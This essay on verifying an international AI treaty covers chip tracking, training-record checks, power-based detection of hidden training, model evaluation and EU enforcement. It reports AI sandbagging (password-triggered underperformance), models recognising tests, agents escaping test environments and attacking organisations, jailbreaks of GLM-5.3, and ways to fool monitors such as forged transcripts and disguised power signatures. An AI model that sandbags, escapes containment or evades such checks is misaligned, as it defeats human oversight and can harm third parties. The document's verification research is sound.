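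The draft treaty's commentary argues that old chips matter even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. It proposes that governments go through sales records, interview technicians who build data centers and, if necessary, send in the police. Hidden chips would also wear out, and their owners could not easily replace them. The upper bound would therefore be loosest when the agreement took effect and would tighten over the following years, provided that the tracking of new chips worked and better algorithms did not make up for the shrinking stock of hidden ones.

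### The cost to harmless uses

A government cap on high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging would fall almost entirely on AI, whereas a cap on advanced logic would also hurt ordinary users by making phones scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about 11 percent of the world's most advanced logic capacity in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into products such as smartphones and personal computers. The same four companies took 80 to 85 percent of advanced packaging after TSMC expanded capacity, and nearly all high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025.

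But a cap on AI alone would still restrict harmless AI, because a hospital that analyzes scans may use the same chips as a laboratory training a frontier model. The draft treaty would permit existing chatbots and allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but it would openly give up whatever good a more capable general model might have done. Its trade rules also extend beyond AI. Exporting any chip of the 28-nanometer generation or more advanced to a country outside the agreement would require authorization. That generation dates from around 2011 and is common in cars and household electronics.

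Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, and they note that a threshold that looks high today may cover much of the industry as ordinary use grows. The draft treaty's threshold is already low. A university department with three standard servers of eight H100s each in the same building would have to declare them. The commentary mentions that the coalition could lower the limit to eight H100-equivalents, and then a department with two such servers would also have to declare them.

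## The case for checking what the chips compute

A register of chips can show that a company keeps 100,000 H100s in a declared data center, but not whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Even the draft treaty built around chip tracking has to let inspectors check what declared chips are doing. Some researchers would put most of the effort into checking what chips compute.

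Proponents argue that checking a computation reveals far more about a model than inspecting a building does. Someone who can check a training run can find out how much computing went into the model and what data and methods the developer used. A computation is also a physical process. Weights can sit on a drive in a drawer, but training or running a model requires chips that draw power and exchange data, and inspectors can compare that activity with the developer's account.

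Checking computations would also allow narrower rules. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. A government that can see only the hardware has to permit or forbid both. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries.

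All of this requires consent, because outsiders can see almost nothing of what a rival's chips compute.

### Shavit's training records

Most later proposals build on Shavit's scheme, which assumes a cheater who breaks the rules only if there is a good chance of still appearing to comply. It works like this:

1. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip in a training run holds a piece of the current weights. At random moments the chip's built-in software, its firmware, briefly stops the work and copies that piece into storage. If the owner knew the schedule, they could swap in innocent weights just beforehand.
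2. The firmware also computes a hash of the piece, a short fingerprint that would come out differently if a single number changed and from which nobody can reconstruct the piece. It stores the hash where the owner cannot alter it.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run: the settings, the data in the order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at intervals. The verifier receives only hashes of the transcript, which commit the developer to one version of events without disclosing it.
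4. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For each one, the developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for it.
5. On machines that both sides trust, the verifier takes a checkpoint $W_i$, repeats the next $k$ steps of training with the recorded data, and compares the result $W'_{i+k}$ with the checkpoint the developer saved at that point, $W_{i+k}$.

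The segment passes if the two sets of weights are close enough:

$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \varepsilon.$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is necessary because tiny differences in how chips carry out arithmetic make two repetitions of the same training drift apart.

A verified transcript would let a government enforce specific rules, such as a limit on total FLOP, a ban on training data that contains code for breaking into computers, or a requirement for extra tests of any model trained heavily in writing software.

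The scheme's weak point is that a developer could forge the training transcript. Shavit adapted the scheme from "proof of learning", a technique for proving who trained a model, which researchers had already found ways to fool. Forgery is harder to prevent under a treaty because a state that has secretly trained a banned model knows the true history and may be willing to spend more on a false transcript than it spent on the training. One defense is to make developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when nobody can know which weights a random snapshot will capture. Another is to start every run from random weights generated by an agreed method, so a developer cannot pass off one long run as several short ones. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret.

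Shavit does not prove that these defenses are sufficient. Committing to training data in advance is also difficult with reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of that data during training. This gap matters more now than in 2023 because developers use reinforcement learning heavily to train reasoning models.

### How much work inspectors would have to repeat

Re-running everything would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier takes a sample. If a fraction $f$ of the segments in a record is false and the verifier re-runs $n$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one takes the same form as for sampled records of use:

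$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1 percent of segments are false and 300 are checked, the chance of finding at least one false segment is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent. If only 0.1 percent are false, 300 checks give a 26 percent chance, and reaching 95 percent takes about 3,000. As long as the sample is a small part of the record, the record's total length has little effect on these chances.

The amount of computing these checks need depends on how long each segment is. In the month-long run on 10,000 H100s from the earlier examples, saving a checkpoint every hour would create 720 segments, and re-running 300 of them would repeat over 40 percent of the training. To limit 300 checks to 1 percent of the original computing, the developer would have to divide the run into 30,000 segments and save a checkpoint every 86 seconds. For a model with a trillion weights, those checkpoints would fill 60 petabytes.

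Random checks also do little against a forger who joins two honest stretches of training with a single false segment. If there are 30,000 segments, 300 random checks would have a 1% chance of finding it. A verifier would therefore want to pick some segments because they look suspicious, for example those where the weights changed unusually much. Inference is easier to sample because each answer can be a separate segment, and re-running 300 answers takes very little computing.

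Shavit uses similar arithmetic to decide how many chips to inspect. Suppose a forbidden run uses $k$ of the world's $C$ chips and each chip saves $r$ snapshots a day on average. After $t$ days, the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and holds a snapshot of it is

$$q = \frac{k}{C}\left(1-e^{-rt}\right).$$

Shavit's example has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100 and each saving a snapshot every ten days. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would occupy about 1,300 of them for 30 days at full speed, so $q$ is about 0.012 percent. For a 90 percent chance of catching the run, inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips a month. If one inspector can handle 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

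Those ten million chips would equal 30 million H100s, more than Epoch AI's count of the world's stock, so the estimate is not out of date. But a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP would require ten times as many inspectors. And because a snapshot is incriminating only if the chip saved it after the run passed the limit, the guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the limit.

### Recording what enters and leaves

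Shavit's scheme needs special firmware on every chip, and many existing chips lack the security features to support it. Later designs put the recording equipment outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable that connects a data center to the outside world.

Data packets carry technical fields with arbitrary values, and a developer could use these, or the exact timing of packets, to smuggle out information. The gateway therefore first evens out the timing and replaces the arbitrary values with random numbers that both sides generate together. Then it computes a hash of each packet's contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer stores the contents. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the developer has to supply the matching data to a secure facility,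 where re-running the computation should reproduce the data that left the building.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives. The developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that the device is sending nothing else.

The gateway prevents the results of a secret computation from being removed, but not the computation itself. This is quite a strong barrier for a model's weights, because two terabytes would take 63 years to get out through a leak of one kilobyte a second. It is a weaker barrier if the developer keeps the secret model inside and uses it for research, because a page of useful conclusions would pass through the same leak in a few seconds. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that monitors on the links between chips, which carry the numbers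 exchanged during training, could provide further protection.

### Telling training from inference by electricity

One claim Amodo would like to make provable is that a given set of chips is doing only inference. The verifier may be able to check this from the chips' power draw, without seeing any of the data they process. Training repeatedly updates the weights, unlike inference, so the two draw power in different patterns.

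In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models new to it. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. The hardest to detect was training only a small set of added weights and mixing this with inference. The software detected training in 48 to 88 percent of these recordings, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the short dip in power when the weights update raised this to at least 98 percent.

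Chips also measure their own power and temperature. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to detect hidden training with 98 percent accuracy, but only 43 percent against the best disguise. The owner's software reports the readings, so a dishonest owner could replay old ones.

A verifier who has to anticipate every way of disguising prohibited work will probably miss some. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore trained a monitor only on permitted work and had it flag anything else. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

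The monitor failed when the reference recording contained some training. Its alarm threshold came from 340 five-second recordings of permitted work, and adding 18 recordings of training raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all of the training in one test where training and inference ran side by side. It gave no sign of a fault and still caught undisguised training, so the obvious check of feeding it a known example would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to control the chips while making the reference recording.

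Putting a probe on every chip would be a large job, but one power meter for a whole site may be enough to detect training, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power consumption rises and falls in the same rhythm. The method tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of data.

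Of eight disguises, only varying the amount of work in each step enormously worked well. It hid up to 73 percent of five-minute stretches, but the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs within a day. In small experiments, training this way took 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same quality. The false-alarm rate over a day was 0.1 percent, so a verifier watching 1,000 sites could expect about one false alarm a day and would need records to resolve it. Other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm.

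These results are more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they doubted that power readings would work against a well-resourced state. But the measurements come from single chips, the site-wide results come from a simulation, and only a few researchers devised the disguises. The distinction between training and inference may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the two could become harder to separate as their computations grow more alike and as models gain more of their ability from computation during inference.

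### Four questions and six ways to answer them

Baker and colleagues divide the whole problem into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that:

- the developer really did the declared work as described (subgoal 1A);
- the declared models, data and code comply with the rules (1B);
- known data centers are not doing other large-scale work that nobody declared (2A);
- nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips (2B).

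The verifier can address 1A by re-running samples, 1B by testing the declared models and data, and 2A by comparing the total declared work with what the chips could have done. Suppose a developer declares that 10,000 H100s took 40 days to complete a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. By the earlier estimate, 30 days should have been enough, so the developer could have used the other ten for a hidden run of more than $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The accuracy of this comparison depends on how well the verifier knows the chips' efficiency. If inspectors cannot tell whether the chips ran at 40 or 42 percent of full speed, a developer with 10,000 H100s could hide about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP a month, half of the strictest proposed cap.

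A cheater will choose whichever task the verifier does worst. If the chance of detection is 95 percent for three of them and 20 percent for hidden data centers, it is roughly 20 percent overall. Baker and colleagues therefore look for approaches that could each cover all four tasks, and find six:

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of what they ran | Both sides must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer | On sale, but probably not secure against a state |
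| Network taps | Devices log data passing between chips or servers | Both sides must vet the devices; analysis is difficult | Pilot on one rack; other versions are designs |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running | The verifier matches the work done to the record | Forged records; needs trusted machines | Tests on single chips; simulations of whole sites |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
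| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Accomplices may lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spying, interception and hacking | Hard for third parties to check | In use |

Combining approaches helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent approaches that each miss 30 percent of violations would together miss under 3 percent. Whistleblowing and interviews are probably not fully independent, because a government that can frighten its engineers out of reporting a violation can also frighten them into lying about it in interviews.

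Methods that rely on people need no new hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked alongside staff, questioned them and examined the equipment could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. This is plausible for a run that needs hundreds of engineers, but less so for one that a small team could start with the help of AI agents.

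### A data center both sides can trust

Re-running requires machines that will not leak the developer's secrets or give false results. Harack and colleagues propose building one "mutually verified data center" for this. Ordinary data centers would need only simple, single-purpose devices to record evidence, and the shared facility would do all the complicated analysis. The two governments would then have to agree on the security of one site instead of every AI chip in both countries.

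Baker and colleagues describe how rivals could run such a place. The verifier supplies the computers, guards them and makes sure they work correctly. The developer's side controls the space around them, searches people as they leave and blocks radio signals, perhaps with a metal enclosure around the room. The developer brings in the data that matches the hashes the verifier has chosen. The computers re-run the work and check it against the rules, and only a short answer comes out, such as "pass" or "fail".

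The facility could be much smaller than the data centers it checks, because it would handle only samples. It would still have to reproduce work done on many kinds of chip, and Shavit expects that keeping its equipment compatible could be quite challenging.

### How much of this exists

Chipmakers already sell processors with "confidential computing", which lets several parties run an agreed program on their combined data without revealing the data to one another. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. The pilot shows that the technique works between cooperative partners, but making it work between rival states is much harder.

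Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. It uses DiFR, a method for checking which model produced an answer despite the small differences between repeated runs. The startup Lucid Computing operates racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team uses them to try to defeat verification methods, and it publishes the results, including failures. A rack holds dozens of chips at most, while a frontier data center has hundreds of thousands.

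Shavit's logging firmware, the gateway and the mutually verified data center are still only designs. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. A more ambitious device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would sit beside the AI chips, monitor their work and possibly block forbidden computations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it as still at an early design stage. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could get around all the technical approaches until substantial further research is done.

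### Objections

The most obvious problem is that records cover only declared chips, and Cankaya and colleagues leave hidden ones out of their design. Supporters reply that checking computations and tracking chips are complementary. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and without checks inside their data centers, any of them could break the rules using declared chips. Checks would force a cheater to acquire a second, secret stock of chips. This is a good answer, but checking computations would still miss any chips that are missing from the register.

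Exempting some chips from monitoring could open another gap. Scientists use AI chips for climate models and other work unrelated to AI, and in 2023 Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish this work from training. Shavit proposed exempting some chips until such a method existed, but the guarantee would then cover only the chips that the owner allowed the verifier to monitor. Gargiulo and Kulp's results suggest that power readings could narrow this gap.

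Critics can also object that a verified training run does not reveal what the model can do, even if the verifier knows the data and code as well as the FLOP. A verified record does identify the right model to test, so that a developer cannot hand over a weaker one, but the testers would still have to know what to look for. Checks on large computations would also miss changes that take little computation, such as a short round of fine-tuning on dangerous material.

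Finally, both sides have to trust the hardware. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and that a state could do far more, including tampering with chips during manufacture. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws once the chips are sold, and replacing four million H100s, about as many data center chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

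Separate devices are the usual answer. They can be simple, both sides can study the designs, and inspectors can take some apart at random. Cankaya and colleagues go further and let each side rely on its own processors, so the only shared parts are splitters and similar optical components with no software in them. But their gateway works only if every signal goes through it, and the verifier would still need people or cameras at the data center to make sure nobody had laid another cable or carried out a drive.

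## The case for testing models and watching their use

Even a complete record of a training run does not show what the finished model can do, so some people want verification to focus on the models themselves. They argue that an agreement about dangerous abilities should be verified by measuring those abilities directly, whatever hardware was used to train the model.

A limit on training compute can forbid harmless models and permit dangerous ones. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above $10^{25}$ FLOP because negotiators fear models that understand pathogens. One developer uses $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train a model that translates speech and knows almost no biology. Another uses $10^{24}$ FLOP to train a specialist in laboratory methods, distilled from a stronger model. The treaty forbids the translator and allows the specialist. A good test of biological skill would classify both models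 correctly, even after better algorithms had made the FLOP limit obsolete.

According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a growing share of a model's ability also arises after training. Users can let a model reason for longer, have it answer many times and keep the best answer, or turn it into an agent by adding tools, a memory and software that lets it act repeatedly. Ansari suggests that an ability that would otherwise take $10^{26}$ FLOP of training might take only $10^{24}$ if the developer compensates with more computing at the time of use. The threshold in the EU's AI Act counts only training. A test can include the tools and the extra computing time, so it can measure what the model would be able to do in actual use.

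### How one state could test another's model

The developer will not want to hand over the weights. The verifier will not want to hand over the questions, because the developer could train the model to give reassuring answers to them. MIRI proposes running only code that both sides have approved, inside a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor that makes confidential computing possible. It also signs a statement of what it ran. A cross-border evaluation could then have four steps:

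1. **Fix the model.** The developer gives the verifier a hash of the weights before the verifier chooses the questions. The developer also commits to the software around the model, such as its standing instructions, filters and tools, because these affect what it can do.
2. **Match it to the model in use.** The test machine signs the hash of the weights it has loaded, and so do the servers that run the model for customers or officials. If the hashes differ, the developer may have sent a weaker model to the test. Inspectors can also re-run some of the deployed model's past answers on the tested weights.
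3. **Run the tests in a sealed environment.** The weights and the questions both go in encrypted, and the machines have no connection to the outside. A test of hacking skill would need an imitation network inside.
4. **Report a narrow result.** The machine might report only that the model stayed below the agreed level on every test. A full transcript could contain a working cyberattack or reveal how a rival's model reasons. The two sides would also have to limit the number of tests, since a verifier could learn a great deal from thousands of yes-or-no results.

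Matching the hashes is hard because a hash identifies one exact file. It changes if the developer fine-tunes the model, or even if the developer only stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. A company that updates its model every few weeks would need constant retesting unless the treaty exempted minor changes, but fine-tuning on a small amount of dangerous material might also look minor.

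The equipment is only partly ready. Ansari examined the documentation of four large providers in May 2026. Google sold suitable protected machines, but its service for running models did not give customers a signed proof of which model had answered. OpenAI and Anthropic documented no such feature. Ansari expects that providers could add this proof within two or three years. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would show mathematically, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular answer, are probably five to ten years away.

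The seal on the test environment also has to keep the model in. One victim of the agents that escaped from OpenAI's cybersecurity test was Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Treaty inspectors would deliberately test the models they feared most, so a model that escaped the test environment could cause the harm the treaty was meant to prevent.

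### What a score does and does not show

A low score is much harder to interpret than a high one, because it shows only that the model did not do the task with the prompts, tools and computing time the testers gave it.

The number of attempts matters even when everything else is fixed. If a model fails a task in 100 independent attempts, the testers can be about 95 percent confident that its success rate is below 3 percent. That may not be low enough, because a model with a success rate of 2 percent has a 13 percent chance of failing all 100 attempts, yet a user who makes 200 attempts has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This is especially worrying for hacking, where the attacker can see at once which attempt has worked, and less so for pathogen design, where checking each answer could take weeks in a laboratory.

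The developer usually knows best how to get good results from its own model, but in a treaty test it has a strong incentive to withhold that knowledge. Inspectors using a poor prompt and basic tools could certify a model as harmless even though a skilled user could do harm with it.

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer might train it to fail certain questions unless the request contains a password, or the model might hide an ability without anyone intending it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams to test whether sandbagging could be detected. One team fine-tuned five models and made some of them underperform under certain conditions. The other team studied the models' answers and internal activity and tried training them further, but could not reliably tell the sandbagging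 models from the others. Methods that relied on answers alone failed when a sandbagging model convincingly imitated a weaker one.

Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task did restore the sandbagging models' full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding its abilities. This may not matter much for a treaty, because the verifier needs to know how capable the model can be made and does not need to prove cheating. Inspectors should therefore insist on the right to train a copy briefly inside the sealed environment before they test it. They would need correct demonstrations for that training, though, and few governments would want to write one that shows how to build a pathogen.

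A model has to recognize tests to hold back only during them. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Models could often spot a test, but the experiment doesn't show that they used this knowledge to cheat. Newer models are probably better at spotting tests. Inspectors could make their tests harder to spot by copying the style of real requests, but this is difficult for questions that hardly anyone asks in real life.

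Test results also go out of date. MIRI writes that in 2026 the abilities of AI systems are still outpacing evaluators' capacity to test them. A test that separates safe from dangerous models in January may be useless by summer if every new model gets full marks. Better agent software can also make a system more capable without changing the model's weights, so the hash will still match but the old score will no longer describe what the system can do. A certificate would therefore need an expiry date and perhaps a list of the software it covers.

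One alternative MIRI mentions is to require a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a particular use of AI is safe. Airlines and oil companies already have to produce safety cases. The requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the model best, but in a treaty the verifier would be reading an argument written by the party it distrusts.

### The European Commission's powers

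The closest working example of official testing is in the European Union, where the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, the office may evaluate a model if the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

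*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission may request the weights, the source code and access to the machines that host the model. Its testers may inspect and modify the state of the system while they interact with it, and they can be given all the access that the provider's own employees have. If necessary, the provider must switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. These rules address two of the difficulties of a cross-border test, because the provider cannot restrict the testers to a weak version of the model or easily learn their questions. But a rival state would almost certainly refuse to give testers this much access.

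The Commission can also act on what it finds. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. In urgent cases with initial evidence of a violation, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. The office is small for this work. Its enforcing unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

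The summer's escapes led to the office's first serious case. According to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January. Stanciuc reports that the Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

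The companies may have a strong legal defense, because both escapes happened during testing. Article 2(8) of the Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use only for research before market release. If courts read these passages broadly, the Commission could not examine a model until customers had it, although a warning would be most useful while the model was still in the laboratory.

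Other readings give the Commission more room to act. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as ending once a company deploys a model, even if only to its own staff, though it acknowledges that the position of general-purpose models remains uncertain. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that the Act may apply to models that a company never releases. Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but this exclusion would be hard to apply to a test that the company meant to keep sealed, even though the damage was real.

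A treaty could avoid this dispute by stating that it covers unreleased models, but it would find it harder to match the Commission's leverage. Companies accept intrusive tests because they want to sell in Europe, whereas a government developing a model for its own use would not lose customers by refusing them.

### Monitoring use

Watching how people use a model can make up for some of the weaknesses of testing, because a skill that testers missed may show up in practice. Most of the necessary records already exist, because providers measure how much text each request involves to bill customers and keep logs to investigate abuse.

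| Record | What it can reveal | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Usage meters | How much work each account gives the model | Say little about its purpose |
| Logs of requests and answers | What the customer asked for and received | Providers keep them for a limited time, and for some customers not at all |
| Customer identity | Who is behind an account | Often falls short of a full background check |
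| Regional records | Where the service received and routed a request | Do not prove which chips did the work |
| Incident reports | Misuse or loss of control that somebody noticed | Depend on the provider noticing and reporting it |

Ansari found that OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google kept its logs for 90 days, or 60 for some advanced models. If treaty inspectors visited OpenAI every 90 days, the logs from the first 60 days would already have been deleted. OpenAI also offered some customers the option of having it keep no content. A treaty could require longer storage, but this would create a large archive of private conversations that foreign inspectors might ask to search.

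Customer checks narrow the search by showing who is behind a suspicious account. They work best against someone who heavily uses a single account under a real name, and much less well against a state that can set up a hundred front companies.

Incident reports can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. The EU requires them from providers of models with systemic risk, but CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) notes that providers of other general-purpose models have no comparable duty. A small specialist model could therefore cause a serious incident without its maker having to report it under these rules. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that AI companies could also volunteer reports of incidents and misuse, much as states give the International Atomic Energy Agency more trade data than their agreements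 require. Krawec rates this as only moderately feasible because it depends on companies being willing. Companies would have more reason to stay silent under a treaty if reporting an incident might mean admitting a violation.

All these records come from a provider that stands between the user and the model. A thief who has copied the weights can run the model without a provider or logs, and can fine-tune it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Some of the controls that Ansari studied, such as limits on how many requests an account can make, sit outside the model. They survive fine-tuning as long as the model stays on the provider's platform, but they are absent when the thief runs it on other machines.

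Secret military use defeats monitoring in a different way, because the state that runs the model also writes the records. It can omit a request, invent a customer or send inspectors to the wrong server. Ansari rated twenty methods of monitoring and controlling models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself, although fifteen rely on technology that large providers already operate commercially. These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and a second person who checked seven of them agreed with five, but the conclusion is hard to dispute. European law does not cover such use either, since the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* explains.

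### The model that nobody presents

Even if the chips are secure, the tests are excellent and the prover cannot make a model sandbag, a state could still keep a stronger model in a building that it has not declared. The model it presents would pass the tests, its hash would match the one on every server that inspectors visit, and the logs would show only ordinary work. Every part of the evaluation would have worked, but the verifier would have learned nothing about the stronger model.

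Better tests cannot close this gap, because a test can examine only the model loaded onto the test machine. A verifier could demand that the state present all its models, but would then need a way to tell whether the list was complete. Records from declared data centers would help if the state had trained a hidden model in one of them, because the training would have left a block of computing time unexplained. If the state had trained it on undeclared chips, the verifier would have to find the chips or detect signs that the model was being used.

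## Where AI capability shows without any inspection

Most of the strongest models so far have come from companies that want customers and investors to know how good they are, so foreign governments can learn a lot from these companies without inspecting anything. Anyone can pay to test a leading model, while the number of chips its developer used may be a trade secret. This suggests that the inverse relation between observability and capability relevance is overstated. However, a state can defeat any test by keeping its best model hidden.

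If the objection is right, a verifier could leave part of the work to the market. That depends on what outsiders learn when companies sell models, publish weights, announce results or talk to the press.

### Models on sale

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model's hacking skills without waiting for the weights and had results by July 23.

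According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 was well behind the best American models. One test measured how far models could get toward a working attack using each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best models reached it for an average of 20 flaws. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to between 28 and 29.

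K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the testers learned that K3 could complete the attack but not how reliably.

Such tests are cheap. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long attempt at the same simulated network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so ten attempts would cost less than $1,000. The tests also let a government measure how far a rival's model is behind or ahead of its own country's models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 of February 2026. An earlier Moonshot model was only a modest improvement on a Chinese rival, but CAISI concluded from its release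 that a growing number of Chinese companies were working near China's frontier.

Some governments learn more from a release than others. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards off, to measure everything the models could do. The public versions have the safeguards on, so a Chinese institute with an ordinary account would probably run into refusals and might rate the same model much lower.

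A developer can also announce a model without releasing it to the public. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. A government without access knew the ability existed but could not measure it.

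### Published weights

Moonshot announced a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in late October and published its weights on November 4. Outsiders could test the model before then through Moonshot's paid service, as AISI and CAISI had done with K3 before its weights were out. Maier's (2026) claim in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check the model's performance figures until November 4 is therefore slightly too strong. But a tester who uses the developer's service shows the developer every question and gets whatever version the developer chooses to run. The service also limited which tests AISI and CAISI could run on K3.

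A foreign laboratory that has a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, remove the safeguards and train it further to bring out abilities that don't show up under ordinary questioning. Few treaties would give an inspector this much freedom. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026), K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. No model with public weights had reached that level before.

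Even published weights can understate what a developer can build. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The public version therefore fails twice as often as the one Moonshot could have released. Outsiders know about the difference because Moonshot told them. They could try to restore the missing skill with further training, but could not be sure of reaching the original level.

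Outsiders may also discover things the developer did not advertise. After Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that benefits if customers think Zhipu is careless. But Epoch AI, which sells no models, also found the model dangerous. Fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser become public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

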